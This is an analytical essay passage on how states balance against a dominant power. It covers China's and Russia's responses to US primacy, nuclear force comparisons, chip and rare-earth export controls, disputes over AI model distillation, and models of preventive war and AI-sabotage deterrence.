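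Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, doubted that weakness alone explained why other major powers had not balanced militarily against the United States. Nuclear powers need only a rough equilibrium, and he did not see why China and Russia could not have reached one together. He thought they lacked a motive because the United States was not threatening to conquer them, their nuclear weapons protected them, and they expected domestic politics to restrain Washington. Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, similarly argued that American strategy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups.

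Military budgets help decide between the two explanations. Governments that were frightened but too weak to win would still have armed as heavily as they could afford. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, most major powers had cut military spending as a share of output since 1995, and most had also cut it in absolute terms, which suggests they were not afraid. Russia is an exception, because its economy had collapsed and it could hardly have spent more.

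Walt's theory also explains why so many states joined the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Poland had far more reason to fear Russia, which had occupied it within living memory, than a superpower across the Atlantic. Japan likewise valued American protection from China and North Korea.

The nearest thing to an alliance against the United States was the "strategic partnership" that China and Russia announced in the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth thought it was mostly talk. Russia sold China weapons, which helped Russian arms factories survive and made up for some of China's backwardness, but neither country made a demanding commitment to the other. Despite the partnership, President Putin moved quickly to align Russia more closely with the United States after 11 September 2001.

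### China after 1991

Unlike most major powers, China built up its armed forces in this period, and three encounters with American power influenced what it bought. The first was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army, which had many of the same types of Soviet and Chinese weapons as China's, lost in six weeks. In 1993 the Chinese leadership issued a new military guideline directing the armed forces to prepare for local wars fought with high technology.

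In June 1995 the American government let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. China, which claims Taiwan, fired missiles into nearby waters that summer and again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election. President Clinton responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no way to threaten the ships. It soon ordered two Russian destroyers armed with missiles that Soviet engineers had designed for use against the American navy.

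On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government blamed an outdated map, but few people in China believed this. The Chinese leadership then put more money into a group of advanced weapons that Chinese writers call the 995 project, after the month of the bombing.

China then built weapons suited to a war near its own territory against a stronger navy and air force. By 2008 it had placed more than a thousand short-range missiles opposite Taiwan. Around 2010 it began to deploy the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit moving aircraft carriers. The later DF-26 can reach Guam, an American island base about 3,000 kilometres from China. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, showing that it could also attack the satellites American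 forces depend on. It did not commission its first aircraft carrier until 2012.

Most of these programmes target something that Posen describes as part of American command of the commons. They would not give China that command, but they make it dangerous for the United States to use it near the Chinese coast, and they cost less than building a fleet to match the American one.

### The United Nations in 2003

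The dispute over Iraq became the main example of soft balancing. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council voted 15 to 0 to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a further resolution that would clear the way for war. On 5 March 2003 the French, German and Russian foreign ministers declared that they would not let such a resolution pass, and France and Russia had the power to veto it. The sponsors abandoned the resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

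Turkey did more practical harm to the American plan. On 1 March its parliament failed to approve the passage of about 60,000 American troops who were meant to invade Iraq from the north.

Paul counted the diplomacy over Iraq as soft balancing, along with Russian and Chinese opposition to the Kosovo war, which NATO fought without the Security Council's authorisation. Brovkin, an editor of the journal *Demokratizatsiya*, saw a de facto alliance between France and Germany, backed by Russia. Layne argued in *America as European Hegemon*, published in The National Interest, that these governments were developing habits of cooperation against Washington. Pape warned that soft balancing could prepare the ground for hard balancing if President Bush continued his aggressive unilateral policies.

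Brooks and Wohlforth objected that all of this could be ordinary politics. Under their strict test, an act is soft balancing only if the state would not have done it had the United States been less powerful. They considered economic interest, regional security concerns, disagreement with the policy itself, and domestic politics as other possible motives. They found no support for the soft-balancing explanation in any of the four cases they examined, which were opposition to the Iraq war, Russia's partnerships with China and India, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, and the European Union's military plans.

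The German case shows why the distinction is needed. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder narrowly won re-election in September 2002 after campaigning against an Iraq war that most German voters opposed, so he had a strong reason to oppose it whatever he thought of American primacy. Allies had also obstructed Washington long before 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth recalled that in the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the American Treasury to undermine the international monetary system.

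Later events mostly support Pape's critics. In May 2003 France, Germany and Russia voted to recognise the American and British occupation authority in Iraq and to lift sanctions on the country. France returned to NATO's military command in 2009, and by 2014 France and Germany were imposing sanctions on Russia. One could defend Pape by arguing that his forecast was conditional and that the United States did not invade another country of that size. Still, diplomatic opposition in 2003 did not stop the war or grow into an alliance, though it deprived the United States of legitimacy and of partners who might have shared the cost.

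### Russia and the enlargement of NATO

Paul wrote in 2005 that NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe had not provoked a strong reaction from Moscow. Seven more countries had joined the year before, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia's reaction soon grew stronger. Putin denounced the enlargement in a speech at Munich in February 2007. In April 2008 NATO's leaders, meeting in Bucharest, declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but set no date. Russia invaded Georgia that August, seized Crimea in 2014, and demanded a binding guarantee against further enlargement in December 2021. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

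Critics warned against NATO enlargement from the start. In 1997 George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, said it could be the most fateful error of American policy since the Cold War. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that the West bore most of the blame for the Ukraine crisis, because any great power would resist a rival alliance on its border. Critics also say that the United States broke its word. During talks on German unification in February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move east, but no treaty included this assurance.

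The critics argue that Russia's response before 2007 was mild because it was weak, not because it consented. Russia objected throughout, but its economy shrank for most of the 1990s, and it could act on its objections only after higher oil prices had paid for new forces.

Defenders of enlargement answer that the new members asked to join because they feared Russia, and that later events proved them right. They add that NATO posed little military threat, since American troop numbers in Europe fell from more than 300,000 at the end of the Cold War to fewer than 70,000 by 2014. When Russia took Crimea that year, Ukraine had been non-aligned by law since 2010. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests an aim that has little to do with NATO.

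When Finland joined NATO in April 2023, it gave the alliance about 1,300 kilometres of new border with Russia. Russia did not attack Finland, and moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. This would be hard to explain if NATO's nearness had been Russia's main fear. Mearsheimer's supporters can correctly reply that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does, but the reasons include history and national identity as well as military danger.

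Enlargement probably worsened relations, and the Bucharest declaration was an especially bad compromise because it alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine or Georgia. But enlargement alone does not explain why Russia tried to conquer Ukraine, which NATO had no immediate plan to admit. Balancing theory fits the reaction of Russia's neighbours better than it fits the invasion itself. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, applied together within three months of the attack.

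### Nuclear weapons as an answer to conventional weakness

A government that cannot match American aircraft or tanks can still use nuclear weapons to make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. North Korea is the clearest case. Its nuclear programme predates American primacy, as it already had a reactor that could produce plutonium in 1986. After losing its Soviet protector in 1991, it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and tested missiles of intercontinental range in 2017.

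North Korean officials gave reasons that match the theory. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, they said that Iraq showed the need for a powerful deterrent. They said much the same about Libya in 2011, when NATO aircraft were bombing the forces of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme in 2003. Rebels killed him in October 2011.

Few other states sought nuclear weapons in response to American primacy. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory during the 1990s. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 mainly because of each other and China. Iran began its secret nuclear work in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq. North Korea did show, however, that a poor country could obtain a deterrent if it accepted isolation and hunger.

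American superiority seems to have had more effect on states that already had nuclear weapons. In *The Return of Nuclear Escalation*, Lieber and Press (2023) argue that American adversaries have adopted NATO's Cold War strategy. NATO expected to lose a conventional war in Europe, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons first. Lieber and Press see the same threat today in Korea, the Taiwan Strait, eastern Europe and the Persian Gulf.

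Russia's published doctrine fits this description. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, the 2024 version requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. They think Russia is modernising its arsenal partly to compensate for weaker conventional forces and partly because its leaders have long believed American missile defences could threaten its ability to retaliate. Russia also wants parity with the United States and the prestige that comes with it.

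China is a harder case for the argument. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds little evidence that China has abandoned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the survival of Communist rule.

### The claim of nuclear primacy

*The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that the United States might soon have nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces in a first strike so that it cannot retaliate. The United States had this ability in the 1950s and lost it in the early 1960s. Lieber and Press thought it was about to regain it, because its weapons had become more accurate while Russia's forces decayed and China's barely improved.

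Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the Soviet Union in its last days, and 80 percent fewer missile submarines. Its submarine fleet made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and otherwise stayed in port. Russian radar had a gap facing the Pacific. China had 18 ICBMs that could reach the United States, all at fixed sites. It stored the warheads separately, and its crews needed about two hours to fuel the missiles.

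Lieber and Press then modelled a surprise attack on Russia. They assigned the most accurate American warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest ones to the forces that could react most quickly. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. The result held when they assumed that American weapons were 20 percent less accurate, that only 70 percent of them worked, or that Russian silos were 50 percent harder to destroy. They said a real attack would involve many uncertainties and they did not think one was likely.

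Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, replied that Lieber and Press's article contained many errors on a very grave subject (Flory, Payne and colleagues, *Nuclear Exchange*, 2006). Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, raised more specific objections in *Open to question* (2006). He pointed out that the United States had also cut its bombers by 66 percent and its ICBMs by half, so the percentages alone showed little. About half of Russia's remaining ICBMs would probably be on road-mobile launchers, which he thought had a good chance of surviving a first strike if Russia operated them properly. He also thought Lieber and Press were wrong about Russian early warning. Missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets, he argued, so an attack would not catch the Russians entirely unaware.

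Other critics accepted the model but disputed its importance. In Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), James Wirtz noted that the attack worked only if it caught Russia at its normal level of readiness. No president would want to launch it in quiet times, and in a crisis, when one might, Russia would send submarines to sea and disperse its launchers. Tom Sauer argued that a single invulnerable nuclear weapon was enough to deter, because hardly any American interest would justify the loss of a city. He expected neither Russia nor China to take significant countermeasures.

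Lieber and Press answered that leaders have often risked far more than one city. More than two million Germans died in a war that Germany's leaders chose to widen in 1914. American leaders in the 1950s planned an all-out nuclear attack if the Soviet Union seemed about to invade Western Europe, even though they could not rule out retaliation. They gave up the plan only when they expected to lose several cities. Lieber and Press also thought it would take "a considerable leap of faith" to assume that China would not respond with a build-up of its own.

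The two countries' forces look very different twenty years later. The table compares the forces as described in that debate with estimates by Kristensen and colleagues and figures from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| | As described in 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ICBM launchers | 18 | 475 |
| Chinese nuclear warheads | 80 to 130 | About 620 |
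| Chinese missile submarines | None in working order | Several, with more under construction |
| Russian ICBM launchers | Perhaps as few as 150 by 2010 | 327, including 198 mobile ones |
| Russian submarines with the new Bulava missile | None | 8 |

China started building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts in March 2020. They contain 320 silos, and China is building another 30 elsewhere. The fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. China has also built mobile launchers, given its submarines longer-range missiles and put about five early-warning satellites into orbit. Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not now stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because many launchers are in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas.

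Counting launchers overstates China's nuclear force. China may have assigned missiles to a little over 300 of its 475 launchers, and it stores nearly all its warheads away from them. American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues did not find loading on that scale in commercial satellite images.

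For decades American officials overestimated how fast China's nuclear arsenal would grow, and they then underestimated its growth when it sped up. In 2025 the general in charge of American nuclear forces said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate", according to Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. That is true only of recent estimates. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020.

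Russia's recovery has been slower. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, was due in 2018, and its flight in May 2026 was the first known success in four years. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Russia could in theory deploy up to 60 percent more warheads by adding them to existing missiles, but it has said it intends to keep to the old limits for now.

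Lieber and Press were probably right that China was vulnerable in 2006, and they expected the United States to have a first-strike capability against it for "a decade or more". The Chinese silos appeared fourteen years later. Lieber and Press's prediction that China would react has held up better than Sauer's expectation that it would not. But the United States never used its apparent advantage to make China give way on anything important, and the advantage had largely gone by the time most people noticed China's response.

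### Would China have armed anyway?

Other states were slow to balance against the United States. China began to change its forces in the 1990s, but it could seriously threaten American carriers only after about 2010, and it began its large nuclear expansion in 2020. Russia started its main rearmament programme after the 2008 war in Georgia. Waltz was right that other states would eventually push back, but American leaders met little organised resistance for fifteen to twenty years.

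China and Russia also relied mainly on their own forces. The chief exception is the treaty Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024, which commits each to help the other if it is attacked. North Korea also sent thousands of soldiers to fight against Ukraine. China and Russia declared a friendship with "no limits" in February 2022, and Chinese companies sell Russia much of the machinery and electronics it needs for the war, but neither country has promised to fight for the other. The more obvious balancing coalition in Asia is against China. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to 2 percent of output, and Australia agreed in 2021 to buy nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help.

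However, a country that becomes much richer usually buys more weapons, whoever the strongest power is. Lieber and Alexander argued in 2005 that China's build-up had begun long before and was aimed first at its weaknesses against Taiwan. The spending figures support them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Chinese military spending has risen every year since 1995, reaching about $314 billion in 2024, or about 1.7 percent of output. The share has stayed at around 2 percent or less throughout, while output has grown about 25-fold in dollar terms. A badly frightened government would probably have raised the share, as the Soviet Union did.

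Economic growth therefore explains most of the size of the Chinese military budget, but not what China bought with it. A government worried only about Taiwan's own forces would have had little use for missiles that can sink aircraft carriers or reach Guam, and none for hundreds of silos holding missiles that can reach the American mainland. China bought these because it expected the United States to intervene, as it had in 1996. American policy could have done little to keep the budget small, short of wrecking China's economy, but it had a good deal of influence over whether China's weapons were aimed at the United States.

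## How other states respond to an AI lead

The United States became the only superpower in 1991 without having to defeat anyone. The Soviet Union broke up, Russia's economy shrank, and China was still poor. A government seeking a decisive advantage through AI would have to win it while China, a rival with nuclear weapons and a large economy, tried to stop it.

The weak resistance to American primacy in the 1990s may be a poor guide to how states will respond to an AI lead. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that states have historically combined against a power that is reaching for dominance, not against one that already has it. No state dominates AI yet. American policy toward China is also more openly hostile now. Washington supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, but since 2022 it has tried to keep China as far behind as possible in chips. If states react to threats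 more than to power, as Walt argued, China should resist an American lead in AI sooner and harder than it resisted American primacy. But a lead in AI is harder to see than a lead in aircraft carriers, and a government that doubts the technology's importance may not react at all.

### Chips and metals

China was funding its chip industry long before the United States restricted chip sales. In 2014 the government set up an investment fund for chip companies, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion yuan, or some $47 billion, in May 2024. As with the Chinese military budget, much of this spending would probably have happened whatever Washington did.

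The export controls of October 2022 had a clearer effect on demand for Chinese chips. Before then, Chinese technology companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips, which were better, and Chinese designers struggled to find customers until the controls took effect. The controls were also meant to stop Chinese factories from making chips at about 14 nanometres or below (a smaller figure means that more transistors fit on a chip). But in August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese electronics company under American sanctions, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a Chinese factory. Chinese factories still cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, so they make fewer and weaker AI chips than the country wants.

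The Chinese government has since begun to refuse American chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, officials reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. Chinese companies seem less keen on this policy than their government, judging by the large sales that American officials have approved. But by accepting worse chips now to depend less on a rival, the government is balancing internally, much as it did when it built missiles against aircraft carriers.

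China has also used its control of raw materials as leverage. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other machines. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these elements and the magnets that contain them. Some carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. On 9 October China added five more elements and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips.

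Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. The suspended American restrictions included a 29 September rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

The speed of these responses is new. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, nine months after the American controls of October 2022. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the controls. China's October 2025 rules came ten days after the American blacklist rule. By contrast, China's first missiles for attacking aircraft carriers came about fourteen years after American carriers arrived near Taiwan in 1996. Part of the reason is that a ministry can write an export rule in a week,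 while a missile force takes much longer to build.

These measures are soft balancing, and they worked better than the diplomacy of 2003, which did not stop the invasion of Iraq. But Brooks and Wohlforth's test still applies, since a state may have reasons other than balancing. China imposed the April controls in response to tariffs, and they had little to do with AI. The measures of December 2024 and October 2025 closely followed American chip rules, and the later one mentioned advanced chips, so the motive is easier to see. China's leverage will shrink as other countries open mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American producer.

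### Cheap models and the quarrel over copying

Chinese companies have given away many of their best models. This weakens the American lead even if American models stay ahead, because American companies cannot charge much for a service that customers can run themselves. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

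This is hard to call balancing, because a company with too few chips to serve customers all over the world has ordinary commercial reasons to let them run its models on their own computers. But the effect on the United States may be the same. A similar dependence arose during the years of primacy. From 2000, American Atlas rockets, which launched military satellites, used Russian engines because they were good and cheap. After Russia seized Crimea, Congress spent years trying to end the dependence.

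American officials say that Chinese companies built these models partly by copying American ones. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that abilities gained by distillation might not last as detection improved. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of this. On 8 September the NSA, America's electronic spying agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory described copying since late 2024, listed the models each firm had targeted, and explained how the firms disguised their requests.

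The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, MeriTalk reported. They advised American companies to share intelligence and, when they suspected copying, to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful.

China replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that foreign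 ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

The two Chinese answers are hard to reconcile. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as a common practice, which a country that relies on its own strength would need less. The agencies' claim also seems to conflict with American policy. If distillation really is the core of the Chinese strategy, American companies could slow China considerably by guarding their own products, and the government might not need to restrict chips so tightly. The small gap between the two countries' models suggests that distillation has helped Chinese companies, but it does not show how far they would fall behind without it.

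The governments are still in contact despite the quarrel. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The commerce ministry mentioned these talks in the same statement as its threat.

### Allies buying insurance

Few American allies opposed American primacy after 1991, and few oppose an American lead in AI, but they worry about depending on the United States for the technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted eighteen allies and partners, including only ten of the European Union's twenty-seven members, so Poland and Portugal would have faced limits that Germany did not. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but European governments had seen that the United States was willing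 to limit their access to chips.

EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe was planning seven "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres) for about €30 billion. She thought Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted to reduce "critical dependencies". trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) adds that the larger sum would come from private investors and the next EU budget, and would pay for computing power and Europe's own frontier models.

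These are plans, and *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the gigafactory scheme was stalling as the leaders met. The €30 billion is about $33 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the $3.1 trillion that Engelsberg Ideas gives for investment in American AI. Even the €500 billion would be less than a fifth of that total. On 30 November advisers presented the Commission with a plan to close the gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). As that title indicates, the Irish government was also defending American technology companies, many of which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

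*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) explains why Europeans might pay anyway. Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If AGI arrives before this changes, the paper expects Europe to have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. The gigafactories would at least give European companies somewhere to train their models at home, although most of the chips will presumably be American. European governments would be guarding against dependence on the United States while staying under its protection, which is not balancing in the usual sense.

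Some governments have moved closer to the leader. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi with American chips. Hosting American computing has its own risks. During the war with Iran, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. This was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking and payments.

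So far no coalition has formed against the American lead in AI, much as none formed against American primacy after 1991. China is resisting mostly alone, but it has moved much faster this time and has targeted supplies that American companies need. These are responses to a lead that nobody thinks is decisive yet. If a government came to believe that its rival's next AI model would make resistance impossible, it might consider attacking first.

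### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Preventive war puzzles economists and political scientists because war destroys things the two sides could have divided, so both sides should be able to find a deal they prefer to fighting. The main answer, which James Fearon set out in 1995, is that a deal may be impossible when one side is about to become stronger and cannot commit to keeping its promises afterwards.

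Suppose two states, one of them weakening, dispute a stake, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Both value each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's, so holding the stake forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. If the weakening state fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the stake for good and the war costs it c, so fighting is worth 5 − c.

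If it waits a year, the rival has better weapons and the weakening state's chance of winning drops to 10 percent. A war would then be worth only 1 − c, so the rival need offer no more than that, or nothing at all if c is 1 or more. The rival can try to buy peace by giving up the entire stake this year, which is worth 1. It might also promise a generous share in later years, but it would have every reason to break the promise once it was stronger. With c of at least 1, waiting is therefore worth 1, and the state fights if 5 − c is greater than 1, which means if c is less than 4. (If c is below 1, waiting is worth at most 1.9 and war more than 4, so the state fights then too.)

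A cost of 4 is 40 percent of everything the stake will ever be worth. The losses from a nuclear war would be far larger, even for a government that believed its whole future was at stake, so the model predicts peace between nuclear powers that expect a war between them to go nuclear. When war is less destructive, small changes in the other assumptions greatly affect the result.

| What the state expects | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
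|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its odds fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year | 3 | 2 | 1 | Fight |
| Its odds fall by 5 points a year, to 10 percent after eight years | 3 | 2 | 2.35 | Wait |
| One chance in three that its odds fall to 10 percent next year | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | Wait |
| Its odds fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year | 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

The second row has the same total decline as the first, but spread over eight years. Each year's loss is small enough for the rival to offset with concessions that same year, so nobody has to trust a promise. This is why a slow spread of AI through armies and economies would be much safer than a sudden leap. In the third row, the state does not know whether the rival's project will work, and it would fight only if it thought the project had more than about a 44 percent chance of success. If the cost were 2 instead of 3, that threshold would fall to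 about 26 percent.

Uncertainty can thus restrain a government or provoke it, depending on where its estimate falls. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but that leaders may also hesitate to take great risks over a danger of unclear size and timing.

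The model also assumes that both sides agree about the odds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they would. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often inaccurate, and a side might go to war without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Suppose the stake is worth 10, war would cost each side 1, and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 6 from fighting, and no division of the stake can give 6 to both.

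### The evidence on preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether states might launch preventive attacks over AGI. They considered four variables: how large and fast the expected shift in power is, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They worked through three scenarios and found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. War seemed more likely to start because a state wanted to keep a monopoly on AGI than because it wanted to stop a rival from getting one first.

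Several differences between the two situations help explain that last finding, which may surprise readers who think of the laggard as the desperate party. A laggard has to attack a project that may fail anyway, in a country that can retaliate. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, may have new weapons that lower the cost of attacking, and can see that its advantage will vanish when the rival catches up. In the model's terms, it has better odds, a smaller c and much less doubt about whether the shift is coming.

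In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash kept both findings but applied the second to preventive "attacks", a wider term than war. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable lead to whoever gets it first. Explaining powerful AI to governments could therefore make an attack more likely, he adds. Speeches about winning the race could do the same, because a rival's government could conclude from them that it is about to lose everything.

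History supports the low estimate. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but President Truman did not do so. American officials studied ways to cripple the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but took no action before China's first test in October 1964. Israel carried out preventive strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States did the same in Iran in June 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, which is probably the best single reason to expect that neither will bomb the other's laboratories.

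The cases are less reassuring about monopolies. Truman's nuclear monopoly gave him only a limited advantage, because the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and a large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. A state with much better AI might think its chances were better. American analysts are also now discussing intervention in public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends that officials rehearse when and how they would intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

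In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up the development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. A faster race would at least shorten the period in which each side guesses at the other's progress. But in the model, a quick shift in power is what makes a state fight, so her argument would hold only if both sides reached AGI at about the same time.

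### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear powers would lose too much by going to war with each other, but sabotaging a rival's AI project with a computer virus may be worthwhile. Suppose a state receives half the stake, 0.5 a year, and expects to lose it once its rival's project succeeds. If sabotage delays the project by a year, the state keeps another 0.5, worth 0.45 today. Sabotage is then worthwhile, and worth repeating the next year, if the state expects to lose less than 0.45 by carrying it out, including the expected loss from escalation. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, ten times the whole stake, a 0.45 percent chance of starting one cancels the gain.

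*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still retaliate after being struck first.

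Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an all-out attempt to build superintelligence gives rival states a reason to stop it. If the project succeeds and its owner controls the result, rivals are at the owner's mercy, and if the owner loses control, everyone is in danger. They also think that stopping the project would be fairly easy. A government that understands this will not make the attempt, and the likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. They regard this as already the normal state of affairs between the great powers, requiring no treaty.

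The attacks escalate in stages, starting with espionage. The second stage is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil training data or damage a model during training, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

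Hendrycks and colleagues give several conditions for the stalemate to hold. Each side has to know the escalation ladder and believe that the other is ready to climb it, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Each also has to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that answers customers' questions, which requires spying or, better, inspections. Companies should put large data centres far from cities, and governments have to keep chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. The least intuitive condition is that the data centres must stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike.

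*Superintelligence Strategy* uses its theory of mutual assured AI malfunction to argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project would concentrate chips and researchers in one desert compound, where satellites could see it and missiles could reach it. It would also have to employ many Chinese nationals, who make up a large share of top researchers. According to the paper, the project's supporters assume China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of human extinction, even though it could prevent either.

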